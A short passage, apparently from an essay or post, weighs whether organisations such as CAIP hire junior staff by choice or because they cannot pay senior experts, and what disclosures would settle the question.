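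Needing several kinds of skill doesn't require the supporting staff to be young. A technical expert with 15 years' experience might have done the job better than a recent graduate, if CAIP could have found and paid one. To show whether they hired juniors by choice or necessity, organisations would have to disclose how many senior candidates they approached first and why those candidates said no. If most refused because of the salary, we should expect organisations that receive new money to start replacing juniors with senior people. If organisations with money to spare keep hiring juniors even when suitable officials are willing to come, they probably want a mix of junior and senior staff.
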